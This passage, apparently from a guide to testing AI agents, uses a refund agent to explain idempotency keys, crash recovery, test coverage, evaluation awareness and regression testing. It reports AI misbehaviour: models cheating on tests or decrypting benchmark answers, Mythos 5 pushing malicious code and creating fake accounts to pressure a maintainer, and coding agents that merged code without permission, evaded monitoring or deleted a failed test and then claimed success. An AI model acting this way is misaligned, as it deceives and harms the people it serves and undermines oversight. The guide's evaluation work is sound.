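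Trying to undo the action is also risky, because the action may never have happened. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call undoing an action that never happened an orphaned compensation. If the agent charged Maria 40 dollars to cancel a refund she never received, she would have paid twice for a broken kettle.

A retry can also turn out well by luck, so RetryBench scores whether it was justified separately from its outcome.

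### A record written before the action

If the server running the agent crashes just after sending the refund request, a runtime that kept its progress only in memory will restart with no record of the request. The runtime can prevent this by saving the intended refund, 40 dollars on order 4417, to disk before sending the request.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime that records each action in two steps. It reserves the action, then marks it as in flight just before sending it. If a crash leaves the action only reserved, nothing has been sent and the runtime can safely continue. If the action is marked as in flight, a payment, for example, may or may not have happened. The record can't show which, so the runtime has to investigate.

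### An idempotency key

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, explains how a payment system handles a retry with the same key. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the system makes the payment. If the payment was already made, the system returns the saved confirmation without paying again. If the first attempt failed halfway, the system finishes the work, or starts again if it had cleanly undone that attempt.

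An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a payment request when the reply to the first one was lost. Retrying is also safe while the first request is still in progress, provided the payment system treats whichever copy arrives second as a duplicate.

The protection depends on how well the target supports it. The payment company Stripe says in *Idempotent requests* that it rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key creates a new request. A runtime that crashes on Friday and recovers on Monday could therefore pay Maria twice, even if it reuses the right key.

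A key can also fail if the target saves it separately from the action and crashes in between. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) identifies such a gap in a system that records decisions about agents' tool calls, based on reading the code rather than observing a failed run.

Many services don't accept keys at all. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models on 12 workflows in which the reply got lost. The researchers counted only runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded. Agents recovered in 33% of these runs when three of the 12 services supported keys, and in 97% after the researchers added support to the other nine.

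Having the runtime manage the key is safer than leaving it to the model. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna got 39 of 40 right. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes with either label.

Xu's runtime calculates the key from the content of the request and an identifier for the particular action. If it used only the order number and the amount, and Maria's order contained two 40-dollar kettles that both broke, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first. Adding the identifier works as long as a retry keeps the old one and a new refund gets a new one.

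### Asking the target what happened

During reconciliation, the runtime compares its records of unfinished actions with the target system's records. To check the refund, it looks up the payments on order 4417. If it finds the refund, it marks the action as complete and the agent can send the receipt. If the payment system confirms that the request failed, the runtime can send it again. If the answer is unclear, the action stays open.

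Reconciliation handles a crash that happens after the confirmation arrives but before the runtime saves it. It can also find a payment when the target has lost the key.

An empty lookup is the difficult case, because the first request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking first can't always prevent a duplicate. Suppose the agent always sends a second request within time $T$ if it finds no refund. Let $\delta$ be the time the first request takes to go through, and $\lambda$ the delay before a payment appears in the lookup. If

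$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every lookup before the retry comes back empty, exactly as it would if the first request had failed. The agent sends the second request, and without a key both go through.

Waiting helps if the shop knows the longest possible delay. In Li's simulation, with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84% of runs. Real payments can be pending too. *FinalityBench* (2026) gives the example of a payment submitted 90 seconds ago that has no outcome yet, so no query can find one. After an empty lookup, the runtime should therefore retry only with the original key.

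### Xu's experiment

Xu tested the three safeguards together, then removed some of them. The target was a simulated system that could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change the status of a case. The ten classes of fault were:

- invalid permission
- a crash after reserving the action
- a crash after marking it as in flight but before it took effect
- a lost or delayed reply
- a crash after the action took effect but before the runtime recorded its completion
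- a failure to save evidence of the action
- a failure to record its completion
- a pause or sudden stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the evidence

There were 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux. The counts below were the same on both:

| Measure | Comparison | Full runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler runtimes | 0 of 200 |
| Unknown outcomes after a crash that followed the action | 100 of 100 without reconciliation | 0 of 100 |
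| Successful recoveries | 200 of 300 without the saved record and related functions | 300 of 300 |

The version without reconciliation also repeated no actions, which explains the paper's title. In the refund example, Maria would have exactly 40 dollars, but the runtime couldn't confirm it.

The result of 100 out of 100 is unsurprising, since a runtime that never queries the target has little chance of determining what happened. It shows how one program behaves and can't be used to estimate how often other systems would fail. The trials reused 24 constructed cases, and both platforms ran the same software. Xu also built the runtime and the target and hasn't published the code or full records, so others can't easily check the results.

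The target's own rules can also prevent duplicates. In a later set of 100 trials with lost or delayed replies, each simpler runtime duplicated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 status changes, because the target rejected the repeated change once the case had left its earlier status. A payment system that rejects second refunds works the same way.

The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards (3.0 against 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 against 318.8 on Linux). The trials included no waiting for a language model, which would make the relative slowdown smaller. On Windows, the median time per action was about 91 milliseconds longer, which a customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice. The 95th percentile was 1.3 seconds longer, so the delay could matter more in a busy system.

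The full runtime also marked an action as complete only after saving the evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. This is probably the right choice for refunds, but the shop needs staff to deal with the unresolved ones.

### When the model chooses what to do next

Xu tested every version of the runtime on the same 96 responses, collected from two models before the trials. This isolates the runtime's effect, because no version could do better by receiving easier or more cautious requests from the models. But no model received a timeout, so the experiment can't show whether a refund agent would check before retrying, change the amount, or tell Maria something false.

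Li tested live models on tasks such as charging customers, publishing posts and sending emails. The six strongest models were told to do everything exactly once. When the reply to a request was lost, they usually checked before retrying, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

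Keys also reduced duplicate actions here. Four models duplicated actions in 28% of runs with the original tools and in 4% when every tool that needed a key accepted one. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate.

The runtime can also repeat an action that the model has avoided repeating. When Li added automatic retries that the model couldn't see, the share of runs with exactly the required actions fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn off automatic retries for refunds unless they carry the original key.

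This kind of mistake can also happen without a network fault. Some agents write short programs that make several tool calls, and a program can crash after some of the calls have taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs to see what agents did after such crashes. The recovery did harm in 30 of 143 cases, or about 25% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Ten of the 30 involved something other than a duplicate, such as emptying a shopping cart or ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would not prevent. Most of the cases came from older models and one small open-weight model, so current models may do better.

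### Why the oracle must read the target

The agent's own account is poor evidence of what happened. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

The runtime's log is not enough either, because it shows a timeout followed by a confirmation whether Maria got 40 dollars or 80. A test oracle that reads only the log will give both runs the same verdict and be wrong about one of them.

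The oracle therefore has to read the payment system's ledger. It should wait until no requests are in progress, then count every refund made during the run. Checking only the final balance would miss a double refund that the agent later reversed. Trofimov and Novikov cite Rubicon, a study that found that even τ²-bench's scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

Xu kept the target's records in a database separate from the runtime's. In 25 trials, the target's records showed that the action had happened exactly once, but the full runtime had not recorded it as complete.

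The oracle also needs testing. Trofimov and Novikov found that their tool for comparing databases had skipped large tables, which made every shopping cart look unchanged. They discovered the problem by testing the tool on known changes. The shop can test its oracle the same way, using its script that refunds Maria twice.

### Crash points for an acceptance suite

Sah and colleagues distinguish interruptions before a change, during it, before the reply arrives, before the runtime saves the reply, and during an attempt to undo the change. With the delayed, repeated and expired requests described above, a suite for any irreversible action should include these cases:

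| Point of interruption | Required result for the refund |
|---|---|
| Before the runtime saves its record | No refund yet, and one after the customer's request resumes |
| After saving the record, before sending | One refund after restart |
| After sending, before the request arrives | One refund after recovery |
| Request arrives only after the agent has retried | One refund |
| Network delivers the request twice | One refund |
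| Partway through an action with several steps | One refund and a matching order record, or a handover to staff |
| After payment, before the target saves the key | One refund |
| After payment, before the reply arrives | One refund, with no false report of failure |
| After the reply, before the runtime saves it | One refund, marked as complete after restart |
| During reconciliation or an attempt to undo the action | No extra payment or charge, and a handover if the outcome is still unknown |
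| Recovery starts after the key has expired | No second refund |

Actions with several steps deserve particular attention. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step workflows partway through. With a separate key for each call, none of the 315 runs recovered. Checking before retrying led to recovery in 80 of 309 runs, and all 80 were in the same workflow.

If a service offers neither keys nor a reliable lookup, the suite should also accept a run that makes at most one refund and refers the uncertain case to a member of staff. The shop can't crash a payment company's servers, so it has to use a mock or a copy of the target to test interruptions inside it.

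It makes sense to run the whole suite with saved proposals first, which tests the runtime without paying for model calls. The shop should then use the live model to repeat every case in which the agent sees an error or has to continue after a restart.

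## What a passed test suite leaves uncovered

A refund agent could pass every test so far, including those with crash points, and still fail on its first morning in a situation that none of the tests contained. Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary software, testers can count the lines of code that ran. That count is a poor measure of coverage for an agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the model, what customers write and which tools fail. Nobody has a complete list of those situations, so testers can't calculate the share they have covered.

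### Five measures of coverage

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop's agent, a high score on any of them can leave out something important:

| Measure | What it counts | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the agent's tools that it used | The run that paid Maria twice used all three tools |
| Paths | Share of the possible sequences of actions and tools | A refund of 400 dollars follows the same path as one of 40 |
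| States | Different situations that the agent reached | A timeout looks the same whether or not the money moved |
| Boundaries | Share of the extreme values of tool inputs | The 30-day limit on refunds is not an input to any tool |
| Models | Share of the intended models | A shop with one model gets full marks after one run |

The path score requires an estimate of how many paths exist, including those that no run has taken yet. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the runs contain $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ appear once and $f_2$ appear twice, the estimated total is

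$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose the shop has seen 12 paths, four of them once and two twice. The estimated total is 16, so coverage is 75%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 19.25 and coverage falls to 68%, even though the shop has tested more. The shop could also reach 100% by repeating the kettle scenario until every path had appeared at least twice. The formula estimates only how many paths the existing scenarios would eventually produce, so it doesn't account for requests the shop never tried.

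The state score is $1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of different states the tests reached and $\lambda$ is the number the team expects for this kind of agent. Reaching 150 states scores 95% if $\lambda = 50$, but 63% if $\lambda = 150$. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a team needs test results to choose $\lambda$. A state also contains only what the runtime has access to, such as tool replies and the recent conversation. It doesn't include the payment system's ledger, so the two timeouts look the same.

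Bhardwaj combines the five scores into a geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero. Smaller gaps are harder to see. A suite that scores 1 on four measures and 0.5 on boundaries gets 0.87 overall, the same as a suite that scores 0.87 on everything, so the total doesn't reveal that the first suite skipped half of the extreme values. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the agent passed, since a tool counts as covered even if the agent misused it.

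Bhardwaj argues that suites with higher coverage should find more faults, as in ordinary software, and points to an experiment with 5,250 trials as confirmation. But the published results mainly describe the length, cost and speed of the agents' responses, and don't compare the number of faults found at different levels of coverage.

The measures are more useful for finding gaps than for declaring a suite complete. The shop can check stored trajectories, without paying for new runs, to see whether any test has led the agent to use the email tool. If none has, it knows what test to write next. None of the five measures counts tool failures, though, and the number of possible failures grows quickly.

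### More combinations than anyone can run

Suppose the agent now has six tools. The shop wants to test seven types of fault, each with three possible durations, at any of the first ten tool calls. That makes

$$6 \times 7 \times 3 \times 10 = 1{,}260$$

cases with a single fault. The number of ways to choose two of them for the same run is

$$\frac{1{,}260 \times 1{,}259}{2} = 793{,}170.$$

At one minute per run, testing each fault alone would take 21 hours, and testing every pair would take about a year and a half. Some pairs can't occur, such as faults in two different tools on the same call, but excluding those still leaves far too many to test.

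Testing faults in pairs matters because an agent may handle each fault well separately but fail when both occur. For example, when the reply to a refund request gets lost, a careful agent looks up the order before trying again. If the lookup also fails, the agent has no other way to check whether the refund went through, and it may send a second one.

Testers often shorten such a list with pairwise selection. They choose runs so that every pair of settings occurs at least once, such as each tool with each type of fault and each type of fault at each position. Ten positions and seven types of fault make 70 pairs, so the shop needs at least 70 single-fault runs. A careful arrangement covers all the other pairs of settings in the same 70 runs. For runs with two faults, roughly 120 would be enough.

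The suite needs fewer runs because it doesn't cover every combination of three or more settings. The double payment occurs only when the reply to the agent's first refund request is lost, so it depends on the tool, the fault and the call at which the fault occurs. The 70 runs cover only a sixth of the 420 combinations of these three settings. The run that combines refunds with a lost reply might place the fault at the tenth call, which the agent never reaches. Tying the fault to the first refund request avoids this particular miss.

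Pairwise selection also works best for software that fails every time the faulty combination occurs. An agent that mishandles a combination one time in ten will usually pass a single run. The shop would need 29 runs of that combination for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, or 2,030 runs to cover all 70 combinations.

In risk-based selection, the tester ranks cases by how likely they are and how much harm they could do, then gives most of the runs to those at the top. If one refund reply in 200 gets lost and each loss could cost 40 dollars, the shop risks up to 20 cents per refund. If one email in 50 fails and each failure costs a dollar of staff time, it risks 2 cents per email, so the tester would run the lost-reply case many more times.

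Testing only the faults ranked most likely and harmful gives up breadth and relies on the team's own guesses. Few people would have ranked, or even listed, the failure in OfficePrism, where an agent passed the text "False" instead of the Boolean value. It seems best to run a pairwise test set for breadth and then repeat the most dangerous cases many times. Both methods draw from a list someone wrote, so neither can select a type of fault that isn't on it.

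### Failures too rare to appear

Random samples of recorded use can contain problems that nobody listed, but only if the problems are common enough. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

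By the arithmetic behind the $3/n$ bound, a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million conversations.

Someone also has to notice new misbehaviour when it occurs. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's live conversations to search for new kinds of misbehaviour, and wanted at most a 5% risk of missing any of up to ten kinds. They assumed that their automated audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, they could count on finding a kind only if it occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A less sensitive audit would also miss problems that occur more often than that.

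For future versions of their replay method, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling situations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the distortion. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a disputed identity, and the agent pays the wrong person in one of every 10,000 of those, or once in 10 million conversations overall. An ordinary sample of one million would contain about 1,000 identity disputes and probably no wrong payments. If half the sample came from identity disputes instead, those 500,000 tests would produce about 50 wrong payments.

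Reporting 50 failures in a million would exaggerate the real rate 500 times. The shop corrects this by weighting each group's failure rate by the group's real share of conversations:

$$\hat{p} = 0.001 \times \frac{50}{500{,}000} + 0.999 \times \frac{0}{500{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

This estimate is much less certain than it looks because of the zero in its second term. Half a million tests of ordinary conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about six in a million, which is 60 times the overall estimate. Oversampling therefore gives a good estimate of the danger the shop already suspected, but the tests could miss a much larger danger among the conversations it assumed were safe.

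Finding 500,000 real identity disputes would also require searching about 500 million records. Most shops would have to generate the disputes with simulated customers, who behave differently from real ones.

The correction fails completely when the new version has an ability that the old one lacked, because weighting can't add a group that is missing from the sample. If the new version can change delivery addresses, the old records contain no case in which a thief asked the agent to redirect a kettle and it did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling would not be enough for such risks. The shop has to imagine these cases and write scenarios for them.

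### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If an agent acts differently because of it, the test results can mislead the shop even when the scenario contains exactly the right situation.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They took its trajectories from live conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and tests of whether a model schemes or cheats. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and for thoughts about how people oversee it.

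| Measure | Traditional tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the trajectory a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning states that it is in an evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about its oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for live ones. This strongly supports using real users' messages where possible. It supports using a simulated shop less strongly, because the language model playing the customer may write in a way that reveals it's a test.

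The detector had an easier task than the model in the test, because it read the whole trajectory afterwards and was asked a direct question. Its near-perfect score shows that the trajectories contained clues, while the lower rates in the other rows suggest that the model often didn't mention them. Many clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The false alarms in live use seem to have come largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

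A shop can remove some of the obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as an order database with only three customers, all of whom have broken kettles. But newer models may need fewer clues to recognize a test.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still be invariant, in which case its results would remain good evidence of how it behaves in live use.

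Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come close to measuring the difference. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far any awareness of the test had shaped the model's choices. The judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, these rates don't measure the direction or size of the effect. The model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have granted, or it might have changed something unimportant.

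Experiments that change what the model believes about the test are more informative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in live use. In these tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in live use, although one might expect models to behave better in a test.

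The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. In the shop's case, an agent that thinks a blocked refund is a test of resourcefulness might try to get around the block, even though it would have stopped when serving a real customer. The shop would then reject an agent that was safe enough to use.

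A test suite can also make an agent look better behaved than it is, because the agent may act differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good results on obvious traps may overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

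This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also fits the OpenAI result better than it first appears to, because the added line announced a test and also mentioned that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose.

Tests of ability can also be distorted when a model recognises them. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Correct answers in those runs were not evidence that the model could find the information by searching.

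The shop can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the effect varies between models and tests. It can run the same scenarios in three versions, with the purpose left out, stated correctly, and stated incorrectly. If the number of forbidden refunds changes much, the original result is poor evidence of how the agent will behave with real customers. If the number stays the same, the shop has some reassurance, but only about the clues it varied.

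The July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, is a good reason not to excuse bad behaviour when a model's reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

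*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. That seems right for a refund agent too, since a real customer's message may look like a test.

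### Testing with real customers

No test before release can include everything customers will do, which is a strong reason to keep testing in live use. In a limited release, the shop offers the new version to a small share of its customers and watches the results before expanding the release. The messages, tool failures and delays are real, and there are fewer signs of a test for the agent to detect.

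Records of real use can reveal behaviour that a team might not have thought to test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

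But these agents were working for real users, who suffered the consequences of any mistakes. Williams and colleagues object to letting an unreleased model act on live systems for the same reason, because the harms that a test should predict could happen during the test. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of its work.

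Suppose the shop handles 100,000 refund conversations a week and the new version pays twice in one of every 1,000. A full release would cause about 100 double payments in the first week, and a release to 1% of customers about one. The small release limits how many double payments occur before someone reacts, though it doesn't prevent the first. It's also slow to reveal rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 1,000 that the new version handles that week.

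Whether that is an acceptable way to learn depends on who gets hurt. The shop can absorb an extra 40 dollars. If the agent sends Maria's address to a stranger, the harm falls on Maria, who never agreed to take part in a test. Once the agent has passed its simulated tests, a limited release makes sense for mistakes that the shop can repair at its own expense. For mistakes that nobody can undo, the shop should block the action with a control outside the model or have an employee approve it.

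The shop can also take smaller steps before it releases the new version to 1% of customers. The new version can first read live messages and propose actions that nobody carries out. This doesn't affect customers, but they never see its replies, so the shop can't learn how they would respond. Next, the new version can propose refunds that are issued only if staff approve them. After that, it can issue small refunds to a few customers without approval.

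All of this depends on noticing failures quickly. Companies increasingly use a second language model to monitor an agent's actions and reasoning and to block harmful actions before they take effect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

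For refunds, the shop has a simpler safeguard, a program that compares every payment with its order. It can find a double payment within minutes, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning, but it misses customers whom the agent wrongly refused, because there is no payment to check. Someone has to read a random sample of the refusals to find those customers.

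## Retesting when the model, tools or runtime change

Suppose the refund agent has passed its acceptance scenarios and served a small share of customers without trouble. Over the next month, the payment company renames a field, a programmer updates a library in the runtime, and the shop switches to a newer model. The shop's test results are now from a version of the agent that it no longer runs.

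### A result belongs to one configuration

An agent's configuration is the exact version of each of its parts, including its instructions, its permissions and any index of policy pages it can search. Changing any part can make the agent fail a test it previously passed, so a pass is evidence only about the configuration that was tested.

Results also depend on the test equipment, such as the model that plays the customer, the model that judges tone, the mocks and the computer. The shop should save a label for each of these with every result. For a text such as the instructions, the label can be a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits a single character. Without these labels, the shop could not easily tell whether a fall in the success rate from 93% to 88% came from the agent, the simulated customer or a slower machine.

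Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but a shop that edits its agent's instructions weekly is unlikely to keep that up. The table lists the smallest reasonable set of suggested tests for each kind of change, based on what each part does rather than on experiments.

| Change | What it can break | Smallest set of tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Almost anything, including the format of tool calls and resistance to pressure from customers | All scenarios that use the live model, including faults and restarts |
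| Model serving (the provider's servers and settings) | Depth of reasoning, speed, completeness of replies | A short fixed check, then everything if that fails |
| Instructions | Decisions about the refund policy, identity checks, tone | A sample of ordinary requests and all scenarios with forbidden actions |
| Tool schema (names, descriptions and formats) | Choice of tool, units, required inputs | A comparison of the mock with the real tool, then every scenario that uses the tool |
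| Runtime library | Retries, idempotency keys, the way errors reach the model | All crash points with saved proposals, then fault scenarios with the live model |
| Data index | Answers that rely on old or missing policy pages | Searches with known answers, then scenarios at the policy's limits, such as day 29 and day 31 |
| Permissions | Limits on harm, and the agent's response to a refusal | Ordinary software tests of each limit, then scenarios in which the agent reaches it |

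The shop can find out whether a reduced set of tests is good enough by damaging the agent on purpose. For example, it could delete the instruction to check a customer's identity and see whether any test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents, using twelve kinds of damage, such as dropping an instruction, removing a tool, swapping the model or cutting the conversation short. The mutation score is the share of damaged versions that the tests detect, excluding those that behave just like the original.

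A high mutation score would be reassuring only if tests that catch simple damage also catch complicated faults. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this for agents on a large scale, and the published results include no mutation scores. But if even one damaged version passes every test, the shop knows which scenario to write next.

### What a new model changes

A newer model can be better overall and still break software that relies on the old model's behaviour. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Code for logins and database queries remained stable, but structured output, which other programs have to read, changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 wrote code that raised a different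 type of error. If a new model wrapped the refund agent's tool calls in an extra layer, the runtime might not recognise them, and customers would not get their refunds.

The researchers ran each prompt three to five times, by hand, on Claude's website, where they couldn't fix the exact version or settings. Their study is good evidence that format changes happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. One database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well.

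Format problems usually show up quickly because the software stops working. A change in how an agent responds to pressure is harder to notice. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, replaced an agent's model while keeping its role description, memories and rules the same. They used three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

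Each run began with a question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then made a multiple-choice decision in one of 12 regulated fields and received a message challenging it. The models promised to follow the rules in all 5,760 runs, and a judging model rated every promise at least 4 out of 5 for commitment. With the role description and memories in place, Gemma complied after the challenge in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%.

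To measure ordinary variation, the researchers ran each model again in a fresh session, which changed its compliance rate by less than one percentage point. GLM and Gemma differed by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2), so switching between those two probably changes the agent's behaviour. The 2.5-point difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because its interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for testing several pairs. GLM and DeepSeek showed no clear difference.

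All three models would have said they would follow the refund policy, so asking a new version whether it will is useless as a test. The shop has to put the agent under pressure and check the ledger instead.

Instructions that work on one model may not work on another, either. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should keep to its established principles didn't measurably help any model. These were small open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect sizes may differ for a refund agent.

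### Changes that nobody announces

An agent can change even when the model's name stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model itself had not changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around it:

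- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. As Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains, a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
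- On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response. Internal tests looked fine, but later ones found a 3% drop in quality, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic says neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

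The memory bug got through code review, automated tests and staff use because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A suite of refund scenarios that each finish in two minutes would miss it too. Customers often reply after lunch, so the shop should include a scenario with a pause of more than an hour. The shop can avoid the wait by moving a simulated clock forward, as long as the runtime uses the same clock.

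Faults in model serving can also affect companies that build their own runtime. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic post-mortem on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to customers' own software. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output.

Testers can also blame the provider too soon when results change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), GPT-4o judged another model's answers while that model adapted to GPT-4o's preferences. Liu then measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the average was 1.18, on a scale where values above about 0.5 are substantial. In June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o and the same procedure, all eight repetitions gave exactly zero.

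Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but both sets of runs had reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which might have substituted a different model or failed to pass on the replies correctly. A rerun through another service on June 27 again gave strong effects, and exact zeros in every repetition could easily come from a broken measurement. The case doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the model, but it shows that a version label is weak evidence of what produced a result, especially when another company handles the requests.

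GPT-4o was the judge in this experiment, not the agent. A shop that uses a model to judge tone could likewise see scores change when the agent has not. It can check by having the judge regrade a fixed set of old trajectories. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones by more than two gradings on the same day differ from each other, the judge has probably changed.

### The test machine matters too

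Agents that run programs can fail because the computer is too slow or has too little memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01). That is more than the five points between ranks 5 and 13 on the same benchmark reported in *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, which also notes that 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents differed by no more than statistical noise.

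Anthropic tested six levels of resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), increasing resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures, while increasing them further helped agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. The developers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set new limits on time, processors and memory. They ran the tasks with generous limits and chose new ones that no longer affected the results.

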